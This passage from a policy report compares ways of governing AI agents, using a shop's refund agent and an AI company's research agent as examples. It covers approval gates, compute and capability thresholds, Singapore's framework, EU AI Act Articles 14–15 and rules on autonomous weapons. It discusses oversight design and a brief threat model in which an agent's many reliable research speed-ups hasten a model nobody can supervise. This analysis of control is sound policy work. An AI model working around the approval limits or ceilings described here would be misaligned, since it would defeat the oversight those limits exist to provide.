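A high score doesn't remove the need for human approval either. IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and gives payments as an example of an irreversible action. Read strictly, this would cover the $40 refund. But IMDA also describes an arrangement in which an agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount, so a shop could reasonably let the agent pay small refunds alone, based on the size of the payment rather than the agent's record.

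Terminal 3, a data-privacy firm in the framework, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll, with a single approval for each batch of payments. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which records the agent may use, the rules for expenses and a ceiling on the total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The director can focus on one decision instead of clicking through every salary, although a wrong salary could still fit under the ceiling.

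Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, followed the advice on gradual release when it introduced coding agents in October 2025. It began with its own employees, on systems that held less sensitive data, and did not let the agents connect to outside tools. It then built central logging and had testers attack its new safeguards before starting to extend access to other agencies. This resembles a staged rollout under the success-based condition, but the case study mentions no success rate that the agents had to reach.

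The European Union's AI Act sets binding accuracy and oversight requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, perform consistently throughout their life and come with instructions that state how accurate they are. For effective oversight, Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it.

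Both articles were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

Article 15 sets no numerical threshold because the "appropriate" level of accuracy depends on the system's purpose. Article 14 applies however accurate a system is, so the provider of a hiring system that is right 99.9% of the time must still make human oversight possible. This oversight doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision in advance. The Act comes closest to requiring this for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, regardless of the system's accuracy.

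### Weapons

The idea that some decisions need a person, however accurate the machine is, is most familiar from the debate over autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules, after 13 years of discussion.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose effects nobody can adequately predict. Better testing could take a weapon out of the second group, but one that targets people would remain banned even if it misidentified only one person in a million, because the ICRC objects to letting a machine's calculation decide that someone should die. Human control of other autonomous weapons would include limits on their targets and on where and when people may use them.

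The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and rigorous testing. That wording leaves room to argue that a well-tested weapon needs less human involvement when it fires, which the proposed ban on targeting people would not allow.

### The refund agent and the research agent

Suppose the shop's refund agent and the AI company's research agent run on the same model, and both now succeed on 99.9% of the tasks anyone can check. For the research agent, the tasks that can be checked are changes that speed up the training software without altering its results. Nobody can yet score its choices about what to research.

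| Rule | Refund agent | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success-based condition | Doesn't require approval for small refunds | Doesn't require approval for checkable speed-ups, but does for research choices |
| Compute thresholds | Duties fall on the model's developer, not the shop | The same model crosses the same threshold |
| Capability thresholds | Refund scores count for nothing | Strong results are evidence that safeguards are due |
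| Autonomy certificate | A ceiling based on when the agent stops to ask | The same |
| Singapore's framework | Tests, with approval for payments that matter | Tests, with approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions |
| EU Articles 14 and 15 | Probably neither applies | Probably neither applies |
| Weapons rules | Irrelevant | Irrelevant unless its work controls weapons |

The verdicts differ most for the research agent's speed-ups. By the success-based condition alone, the agent looks very reliable, since its work is measurable and almost never wrong. Under a capability threshold, the same record is a warning, because a thousand correct and individually harmless speed-ups could hasten the arrival of a model that nobody is ready to supervise. No end-to-end test of a single speed-up would count that as a failure.

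A fixed limit on compute for the agent's experiments, or a waiting period like Anthropic's, would address this danger better than a higher success threshold. Raising the threshold from 99.9% to 99.99% would only make the agent better at accelerating research.

Capability thresholds don't help govern refunds, because they cover catastrophic abilities and paying the wrong customer isn't one. A model could pass every safety review at its developer and still get one in ten of a shop's refunds wrong.

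Compute thresholds can't separate the two agents, because both use the same model and the thresholds measure only the compute used to train it. The resulting duties can still differ. California's law requires large developers to report regularly on catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and this would cover the research agent. In Europe, the Commission's guidelines would generally treat the shop as the model's provider only if it retrained the model with more than a third of the original compute, which few shops will do.

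The EU AI Act's articles on accuracy and oversight don't apply to either agent, because neither refunds nor research is on the list of high-risk uses. The Act also exempts much research and testing on AI before it goes on the market. The shop does have to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI. If the refund agent began deciding who qualified for a public benefit, both articles would apply to it, even if its success rate stayed the same.

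| Rule | What someone measures | Who measures it | What a high score does | What happens if nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success-based condition | End-to-end success on a task class | The organisation using the agent, or a regulator | Removes one barrier to acting without approval | A person keeps approving actions |
| Compute thresholds | Operations used in training | The developer | Triggers reporting and safety duties | The duties may go unenforced until a regulator investigates |
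| Capability thresholds | Dangerous abilities, or the pace of AI research | Mostly the developer, sometimes with outside reviewers | Triggers security, a safety argument or, at OpenAI's highest level, a halt | Often nothing, unless the developer acts as a precaution |
| Autonomy certificates | When the agent involves its user | An independent issuer | Depends on the issuer; needing less help leads to a higher level | The agent has no certificate, and the proposal doesn't say whether it may still operate |
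| Singapore's framework | Task execution, compliance, tool use and robustness | The organisation using the agent | Supports a wider release, but high-stakes actions still need approval | The framework imposes no penalty |
| EU Articles 14 and 15 | Accuracy and robustness, with oversight built in | The provider, with outside assessment for some systems | Helps meet Article 15 but leaves Article 14 in force | Once the articles apply, the provider may not lawfully sell a high-risk system |
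| Red Cross proposal on weapons | Whether people can predict and limit the effects | The armed forces | Never permits an autonomous weapon that targets people | A weapon with unpredictable effects is banned |
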